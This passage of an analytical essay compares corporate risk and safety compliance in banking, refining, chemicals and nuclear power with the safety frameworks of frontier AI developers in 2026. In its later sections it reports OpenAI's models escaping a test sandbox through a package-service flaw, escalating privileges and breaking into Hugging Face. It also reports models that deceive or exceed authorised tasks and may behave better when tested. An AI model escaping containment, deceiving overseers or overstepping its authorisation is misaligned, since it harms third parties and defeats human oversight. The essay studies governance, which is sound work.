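Something other than risk management could also explain each result. A bank that had already decided to expand into derivatives would want a chief risk officer to manage them. A cautious bank might choose both low risk and a strong risk department, without the department causing the low risk. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, and still found a link between stronger risk departments and lower tail risk. They acknowledged that a bank could become more cautious and strengthen its risk department in the same year.

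### When the law made banks appoint them

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test because it forced some banks to create these functions. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a committee or an officer with the change at banks that already had them. It also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

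Risk fell across the industry after the act, but it fell no more at banks that had to add a committee than at other banks. One of the two methods found weak evidence that adding a chief risk officer increased risk, and the other found no effect. Banks' annual reports used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues do not think they have refuted Ellul and Yerramilli. They tested whether having an officer and a committee helps, and suggest that other aspects of risk management matter more. They also could not tell from public documents whether an officer reported to the chief executive and the committee, as the act required. Their results apply mainly to medium-sized banks in the calm years after a crisis, and a department that prevents one collapse in thirty years could easily appear to have no effect over five.

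JPMorgan had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee in 2012 but still lost $6 billion that year on a flawed trading strategy, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out.

In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) compared banks that the act forced to create a risk committee with banks that had created one voluntarily before 2010. The banks that were forced to create one did not become less risky. Those that had done so voluntarily had lower tail risk afterwards, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Banks whose voluntary committees had more expertise in risk also had fewer bad loans. This supports the idea that early adopters are sincere, which Westphal and Zajac found for incentive plans but Kalev and colleagues did not find for diversity measures. However,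 banks that volunteer may already take risk seriously, so the committees may not have caused the improvement.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees. The chairs said their committees question management and talk to the chief risk officer without going through the chief executive, though they had reason to describe their own work favourably. They also said that an average of 54% of meeting time went on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections and checking that the bank had met its mandates. This left less time for the monitoring the committees were set up to do.

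A frontier developer's board could have the same trouble. Its members would have to review the published framework, the quarterly summaries for California, the disclosure statement for New York and the Illinois audit before considering whether the last round of tests was any good.

### Good injury figures at a dangerous refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an outside review, and BP set up and paid for a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker.

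According to Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had emphasised personal safety and made real progress on it, but had mistaken its falling injury rate for a sign of "acceptable process safety performance".

Personal safety means protecting workers from hazards such as falls and burns. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic material inside tanks and pipes. Measures for one do little for the other; handrails, for example, do not stop a tower from overflowing.

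A refinery has enough minor injuries each year for a manager to see whether a new rule is working, but in most years it has no major explosions, whether or not it is well run. A company can therefore judge its work on **frequent small harms** by counting them, which it can't do for **rare large harms**. A company that wants figures will tend to use the ones it has, and its staff will work on improving them. BP's programme prevented injuries, and its success made the remaining danger easier to overlook.

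The panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries, according to the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). In its own report, the CSB told BP to appoint a director with process safety expertise, improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, attributed the failure to how BP was organised. In *Failure to Learn* (2008), he argued that BP's bonuses rewarded profits and low injury rates, while the engineers who understood explosions were too junior to overrule the managers who ran the refinery. Five years before the Texas City explosion, Hopkins had described the same misplaced confidence in injury figures in his book on the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia.

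Small events can still warn of large ones if they share a cause. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same part of the Texas City unit several times in the preceding decade without exploding. Those releases were much better evidence of the coming disaster than the number of sprained ankles. At an AI developer, the equivalent of the injury rate might be the number of privacy complaints or the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Both are worth improving, but they are weak evidence about whether a model would try to escape monitoring, and a single attempt, even a harmless and clumsy one, would be stronger evidence.

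In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish safety activities from the protection they provide. **Safety work** is whatever people do in the name of safety, such as training, audits, risk assessments and meetings. The **safety of work** is how well people exposed to a danger are protected from it. Some safety work changes equipment or the workplace directly, but much of it maintains the company's own rules, reassures staff that the company cares, or shows outsiders that the company is in control. Companies need these things for their own reasons and will keep doing them whether or not they protect anybody.

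Rae and Provan's distinction is close to means-ends decoupling, but it also leaves room for demonstrating safety to a regulator as a task worth doing well. It is a mistake, though, to count that task as protection. A developer's published summary of a bioweapons test is safety work of this kind, while the locks, filters and withheld features that follow from the test protect people.

### The chemical industry's promise without penalties

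The chemical industry created its best-known safety programme after a disaster at one company. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole American industry, and the share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

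Like SB 53, Responsible Care let each company set its own targets. Its pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify an amount, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

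King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. The industry was getting cleaner, but members were improving more slowly than non-members. They argued that this was because membership made good and bad companies look alike, so a poor performer could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

Defenders of the programme answered that it had changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one of them said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that the industry had added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members also had to obtain third-party certification.

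Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether certification reduced accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change at members' plants with the change at other companies' plants and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement, so the result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

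The programme's early record looks better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership made accidents less likely. Because unusually safe or unusually dangerous companies might have been keener to join, they isolated differences in membership that came from regulators' pressure over pollution, which should have had no direct effect on accidents at a given plant. In related work, however, they found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants.

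One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If so, weak self-regulation can work when a company already wants the result and mainly needs to learn how to achieve it. This fits a frontier developer protecting its model weights more closely than it fits a developer whose model might help a stranger make a weapon.

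### How the nuclear operators' institute gained force

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of that year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the operators' position after the accident. The public did not distinguish between them, so one more meltdown could have shut them all down.

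INPO had little power at first. Its inspectors spent weeks at a plant, accompanied by staff from other operators who knew what good practice looked like, but a chief executive could ignore their report. According to Rees, INPO built up pressure by grading the plants and discussing the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to sit among people whose business that plant endangered. The grades also came to affect what operators paid for insurance.

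The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut down a reactor, backed INPO's efforts. Every operator knew that INPO could pass its findings to the commission, though it seldom needed to. King and Lenox note that it did so twice, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of the cases.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO once established |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | INPO staff and people from other operators inspected each plant |
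| Who saw the results | The trade association | Other chief executives, and in serious cases the regulator |
| What a poor performer risked | Embarrassment, offers of help and, in theory, expulsion | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and a possible shutdown |
| Shared fate | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong after Three Mile Island |
| Evidence of results | Slower cuts in pollution than at non-members, but fewer accidents | Rees's account of better-run plants |

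In both industries, one company's mistakes could hurt the others, so that alone does not explain why INPO became the stronger body. A company in that position has a reason to want its rivals to operate safely, but also to let someone else pay for the improvement. INPO's inspections showed which companies were free-riding, and the others could use the regulator as a threat against them.

An industry body can also weaken the shared fate that led companies to create it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how far an accident at one American chemical company harmed the others. The damage to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. King and Lenox's findings suggest that the programme did not make it easier to tell careful companies from careless ones, a change that could have explained the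 smaller damage. If so, the programme gave its members unearned relief from pressure.

The evidence that INPO improved safety is weaker than its reputation suggests. Rees's detailed history covers one organisation and has no comparison group. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained years of experience, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Peer inspection also missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid.

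King has since drawn similar lessons from several self-regulatory programmes. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from government or campaigners, have an impartial party check compliance, and give members a forum to revise the rules as circumstances change.

### Money laundering and the volume of reports

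Anti-money-laundering work shows that a large, busy and mostly sincere compliance function can still produce reports that law enforcement rarely follows up. Banks must identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 of them. They employed more than 14,000 people on this work and had filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the typical bank, about 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

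The 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because the institute wants lighter rules and the police can use a report without contacting the bank. But estimates of the effect on crime are low. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, argued in 2020 that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs far more than it recovers.

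These figures are open to dispute because nobody knows how much money criminals launder, and seizure totals leave out any crime the rules deter. A report can also help convict a fraudster without recovering any money. But after decades of work, supporters of the system cannot point to good evidence that it has reduced crime by much, so a compliance function can evidently survive for a long time without such evidence.

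The economist Előd Takáts offered an explanation for why banks file so many reports in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A regulator can fine a bank for failing to report a payment that later turns out to be criminal, but it rarely punishes a bank for reporting an innocent one. Higher fines therefore lead banks to report more, which can eventually make the reports less informative because investigators cannot find the important cases among the rest.

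Some banks simply break the rules. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. The authorities could prosecute because the bank had neglected a legal duty. They have no comparable way to penalise means-ends decoupling, where a bank monitors everything and files every report on time but catches hardly any criminals.

State AI laws give developers a similar reason to over-report incidents, since the laws can penalize them for failing to report but not for reporting unnecessarily. There will be far fewer reports, though, and California could read them all. A more likely problem is that the reports describe what staff already know how to detect, and the regulator takes a steady flow of them as reassurance about dangers they don't cover.

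### Conditions that separate success from failure

Four conditions distinguish the better cases from the worse ones:

- **Staff measure the danger itself, or something that leads to it.** BP counted injuries, and banks count reports. INPO sent people who could recognise a badly run reactor to look at one.
- **The people responsible for risk do not gain when the company takes more of it.** This is the lesson of the American risk officers who promoted derivatives, if Pernell and her co-authors have explained them correctly.
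- **They have expertise and a direct route to the board.** Banks whose risk functions had more weight did somewhat better, whereas banks that filled the posts because the law told them to did not.
- **Somebody outside the company inspects the work and can make failure expensive.** INPO had this. Responsible Care in its first decade did not.

The evidence for the four is uneven, and no case isolates the effect of any one of them. The study of Dodd-Frank, which has the strongest research design, produced a null result. It shows that creating a post is not enough, but it cannot establish what else was needed. The encouraging findings come from correlations among banks and from one well-told history of the nuclear industry.

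A frontier developer's board could meet the second and third conditions by changing bonuses and reporting lines, and legislators could meet the fourth. The first is harder to meet because even an incorruptible compliance chief with direct access to the chief executive would have no reliable test for loss of control.

Each comparison with AI also has limits. A bank's risk officer gets new prices every day and can compare the bank's forecasts with what happened, and most of the losses are in money. The physics of a refinery is settled, and engineers knew what happens when a tower overflows, so BP's problem was getting that knowledge to people with authority. An AI developer may face dangers that nobody in the company understands. An advanced AI model might also behave better because somebody is testing it, unlike a share price or a refinery tower.

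Nuclear power is the most attractive precedent but perhaps the hardest to copy. Most American nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete for customers and staff, and competition law may limit what they can agree on. An accident at one developer might bring new rules for all of them, but it might also send its customers to a rival. The nuclear regulator could close a reactor, while SB 53 lets California seek a fine. Banks' controls against money laundering are a closer match in one respect, because criminals change their methods to get round them, as people trying to misuse an AI model will.

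### Learning without a past disaster

The most important difference is that the other industries had already had disasters. Nuclear operators could study Three Mile Island minute by minute. Chemical companies had Bhopal, refiners had a long list of explosions, and banks had centuries of failures. Investigators had worked out what went wrong, so inspectors knew what to look for. AI developers have no mass-casualty accident of their own to study.

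Companies don't always learn from disasters. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks that suffered most in 1998, when a financial crisis in Russia shook markets around the world, had weaker risk departments than other banks over the following decade and improved them no faster. They took this as a sign that a bank's appetite for risk is part of its business model and hard to change. BP likewise could have learned from the earlier disaster at Longford.

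An industry can learn from near misses some of what it would otherwise learn from disasters. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the plant with the corroded lid. Instruments misled the operators there much as they would later mislead the crew at Three Mile Island, but the Davis-Besse operators realised what was happening in time. Nobody made sure that the Three Mile Island operators knew about the incident. INPO later made circulating reports of near misses one of its main tasks.

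Other developers could benefit in the same way from the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, if they find out how the models got out and which controls failed. State law requires developers to report such incidents to the government, but not to their rivals. The lessons may also become outdated sooner. A valve of the same design will probably stick in the same way ten years later, but a developer may replace its model within months, and the next one may escape in a different way.

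## Whether compliance documents govern decisions at frontier AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents about catastrophic risk, one explaining how the company meets its legal duties and the other setting out its own safety policy. During 2026, the two companies between them had to decide whether to release a model that had done badly in tests, what to tell the public about experiments that went wrong, and whether to keep a promise that had become burdensome. These decisions are more direct evidence of whether compliance documents govern AI companies than anything banks or refineries did, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies, their critics and an undecided lawsuit.

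### Who owns which document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI models. Anthropic said the framework would serve as "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", and that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary and reflect "what we believe best practices should be", even where those go beyond or differ from the law.

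The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds that the company wants the policy to focus on the risks it cares about most and will deal with other legal duties elsewhere. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

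OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said its existing Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and that the new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to "specific regulatory obligations".

Lawyers have most of the control over the text of OpenAI's compliance framework. Safety staff, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and other executives may all propose updates, but OpenAI assigns its legal function to oversee the process and determine which updates are needed. Material changes go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a weaker term than approval. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of experts, makes recommendations on whether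 a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

### What each document counts as a catastrophe

The documents do not use the same definition of the thing they are supposed to prevent.

| Text | What counts |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident |
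| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, with no number |

OpenAI's version of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits serious injuries and adds "losses". An accident that killed ten people and badly injured two hundred would meet the statute's definition, but would not meet OpenAI's numerical example unless it was also very costly. This difference probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI also states that the document covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. The omission may just be shorthand, and *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) also leaves out injuries. But an employee who relied on the company's document without reading the statute would be applying a narrower test.

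Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) concerns much larger disasters than California's law does. An accident that seriously injured 51 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would be far too small to count as one under the RSP. The voluntary policy demands more than the law does, but about a smaller set of dangers, so it is a little misleading to describe it as going beyond the law.

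Each company's compliance framework also covers at least one catastrophic risk that is missing, or allegedly missing, from the policy the company describes as central. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 of the RSP removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. Anthropic's compliance framework covers all three. OpenAI's compliance framework has separate tiers for loss of control. A watchdog group quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for that risk.

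OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal models only "in some cases", whereas Anthropic covers them in its voluntary policy. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses risks of sabotage or automated research well above those it has already analysed publicly, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. It also promises to include such models in its regular Risk Reports, published every three to six months.

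### Two explanations for the split

SB 53's penalties encourage lawyers to keep ambitious promises out of the compliance framework. A pessimist would therefore expect the law to govern a document that nobody uses to make decisions.

The companies say the split lets them set ambitious goals, because a company like Anthropic would set easier safety goals if it could be fined for missing them. The RSP now requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets against which Anthropic grades itself, and Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments". The policy also includes other measures that California does not require. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Williams and Freund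 thought the Risk Reports were valuable partly because no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed.

These explanations are compatible, because a company can sincerely want a policy stricter than the law and also want to be free to drop it. The usefulness of such an arrangement depends on whether the company keeps the voluntary policy when it becomes burdensome, and on whether anybody follows the legal document at all.

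The second of these can be hard to check, since many frameworks don't specify what follows from crossing a threshold. A company can cross even a numerical threshold without breaking its framework if the framework doesn't require it to do anything next. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, compared developers' frameworks in November 2025. Meta's described catastrophic outcomes for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, each with one or two threat scenarios and examples of the model abilities that would make them possible. But the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no matching measures of whether Meta's safeguards were good enough for each scenario. Another framework set numerical thresholds for misuse and loss of control without connecting them to any threat scenario or particular safeguard.

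The comparison came out before SB 53 took effect, and the companies may have improved their frameworks since. It also covers only documents. A developer with a vague framework could have excellent safeguards, and one with a detailed framework could just as easily have poor ones.

### Two accusations that OpenAI broke its own rules

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first public accusation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

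OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also said that its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy. According to Nolan, OpenAI added that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxies.

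Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the same documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model had already ranked first in tests of autonomous work. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had a policy and didn't carry it out. OpenAI says it followed the policy, but even then the decision depended on a test of something it could not reliably test. The timing of the clarification also matters, because a developer that rewrites its framework has to justify the change in public, while one that reinterprets an unclear sentence can say it has changed nothing. The people known to have backed the release were safety staff, through the advisory group. OpenAI has not said that lawyers shaped the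 interpretation.

In September, when OpenAI already had its separate compliance framework, the Midas Project made the second accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. Forlini reports that OpenAI published none of that framework's risk tiers for its three major releases since May (GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). The most serious gap was on loss of control, because the assessments OpenAI did publish followed the Preparedness Framework.

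OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how the company's practices fit particular legal requirements.

OpenAI promised to estimate risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It might therefore argue that a tier was not practicable, or that staff assigned one and did not publish it. Either argument would be weaker against SB 53's separate duty to publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments at launch. The omission seems almost trivial for cyber risk, because OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, a level whose description is close to the compliance framework's third tier, and could have copied the result across. It had no equivalent result to copy for loss of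 control.

OpenAI did apply a safety policy to Astra and gave it the company's highest cyber rating, though that rating was commercially unwelcome. It allegedly did not use the document written to satisfy the law. This is nearly the opposite of the usual account of decoupling, in which a company ignores its ideals and attends to its legal paperwork. It is consistent with the prediction that executives who fear a catastrophe will rely on safety staff and sideline compliance.

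### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested OpenAI's safeguards more severely than any release. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them. It confined the models to an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. From there they broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its experiment.

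California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that the company misled the public by claiming to test dangerous models under close supervision. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though the introduction does not name those policies.

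California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that the company then obstructed the investigation by refusing to describe all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI disputes these allegations. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found.

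According to KQED, OpenAI did restrict the sandbox's outbound connections, as it promised in its compliance framework, but the models got out through the one that remained. That safeguard existed but was too weak. Monitoring may have failed for a different reason. If California can show that OpenAI promised constant oversight and nobody was watching, or that people saw warnings and carried on, then the company clearly didn't do what it said. A court may eventually settle this. It would also help to know which policy OpenAI allegedly broke, because breaking an obscure rule about server settings would be much less relevant to catastrophic risk than breaking the Preparedness Framework.

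SB 53 played little part in this. KQED reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, though this is arguable because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. California instead sued under a general law against unfair business practices and under public-nuisance law. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations by each. The court could count many more. The state also wants orders forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models, and complying could cost the company far more than the fines.

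The choice of law weakens one advantage of keeping two documents. If California wins, a company may be liable for misleading people about its safeguards wherever it described them, including in a voluntary policy or a blog post. Lawyers would then have reason to read everything the safety staff publish. It is unclear whether they would insist that the safeguards be in place or delete the sentences that mention them.

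In August, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring. These measures change how engineers work and address the route the models took in the intrusion. Security and safety staff presumably designed them. Another company's security team prompted the changes by noticing the intrusion, which OpenAI had missed.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

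On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

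The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three also wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A developer needs rules about confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them like anyone else. But on either account, OpenAI firmly enforced its internal policy on secrecy. When executives fire people for breaking one rule while defending themselves against claims that the company broke others, staff get a fairly clear idea of which rules to worry about. That impression could change how they behave even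 if it is unfair to OpenAI.

SB 53 may not have helped the three who were dismissed, because its whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to outside evaluators, even though developers depend on such evaluators to check their work. Management decided to dismiss them, and nobody has said publicly what part, if any, compliance staff played in the investigation.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

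Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that language on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on all developers, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

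Williams and Freund describe a second justification. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt, which gave the company a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Strict consequences can make assessors less honest, particularly when the company assesses its own model.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second had a broader footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely, but they fault Anthropic for not correcting the many people who took the commitment as binding.

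Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead, until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at about twice its former pace, probably in part because of automated research. In other situations, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It had committed to protecting the weights of future models against the most capable governments, but that commitment became a recommendation for the whole industry.

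Two months before the change, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". It abandoned this one openly, publishing the new text and a long explanation. But the law did not govern the change, because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Moving it into the compliance framework would have provided only limited protection, since a developer may lawfully weaken that document too.

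Williams and Freund credit Holden Karnofsky with leading the rewrite, and nothing suggests that lawyers pushed for it. The reasons given are about competition and safety research. People who work on catastrophic risk concluded that a unilateral pause could do more harm than good. Williams and Freund, both GovAI researchers, reacted unfavourably at first but found the argument largely persuasive. Whether or not the argument is right, it counts against the view that the law would work if safety staff were in charge of it, because safety staff face the same competitors as everyone else at the company.

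Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest index of nine AI companies, which KQED cites. The four may be copying one another, as the companies in Westphal and Zajac's study of stock buybacks seemed to do, but competition alone could explain the changes.

Anthropic's frequent revisions to the RSP since February suggest that it did not adopt the policy purely for show. It revised the RSP four more times by July, strengthening some provisions and weakening others. One revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Another reduced the number of staff guaranteed to see a completely unredacted Risk Report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic has repeatedly changed the threshold for automated research because, it admits,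 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic also reported in April that it had met two goals on its safety roadmap: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. So the roadmap does seem to lead to work getting done. But both goals were to start or finish an activity, and it is too early to say whether either made a model safer.

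### Delays that cost the companies something

The best evidence that safety policy can constrain company decisions comes from two delays in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

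Research on decoupling predicts the widest gap between policy and practice in this situation, but here OpenAI acted on the test result. Safety staff supplied the result, and executives presumably had to accept it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost only one model and perhaps some weeks of sales.

OpenAI may have had other motives for shelving the model. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and OpenAI had just spent the summer explaining the consequences of the second problem. California also announced its investigation of the company in September, the month the shelving became public. An executive could have withheld the model to protect customers or avoid more trouble with the state, and cited the alignment standard as a convenient reason. Even then, the company had a standard to cite and must have run the tests.

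On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

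Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its promise to pause. The RSP does not appear to have required this. Amodei did not present the delay as a response to one of the policy's triggers, and in February the company had left itself free to make such decisions case by case. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leadership will make some sacrifices for safety, but rather poor evidence that a document governs what they do, since Amodei could also have chosen not to wait the six weeks.

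The benefit may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Six weeks of security work could still be worthwhile.

### Where compliance staff had a say

There is no public evidence that compliance staff changed the outcome of any of these decisions. Safety staff tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and the advisory group backed GPT-5.3-Codex. Amodei announced the training delay, and people working on catastrophic risk rewrote the RSP.

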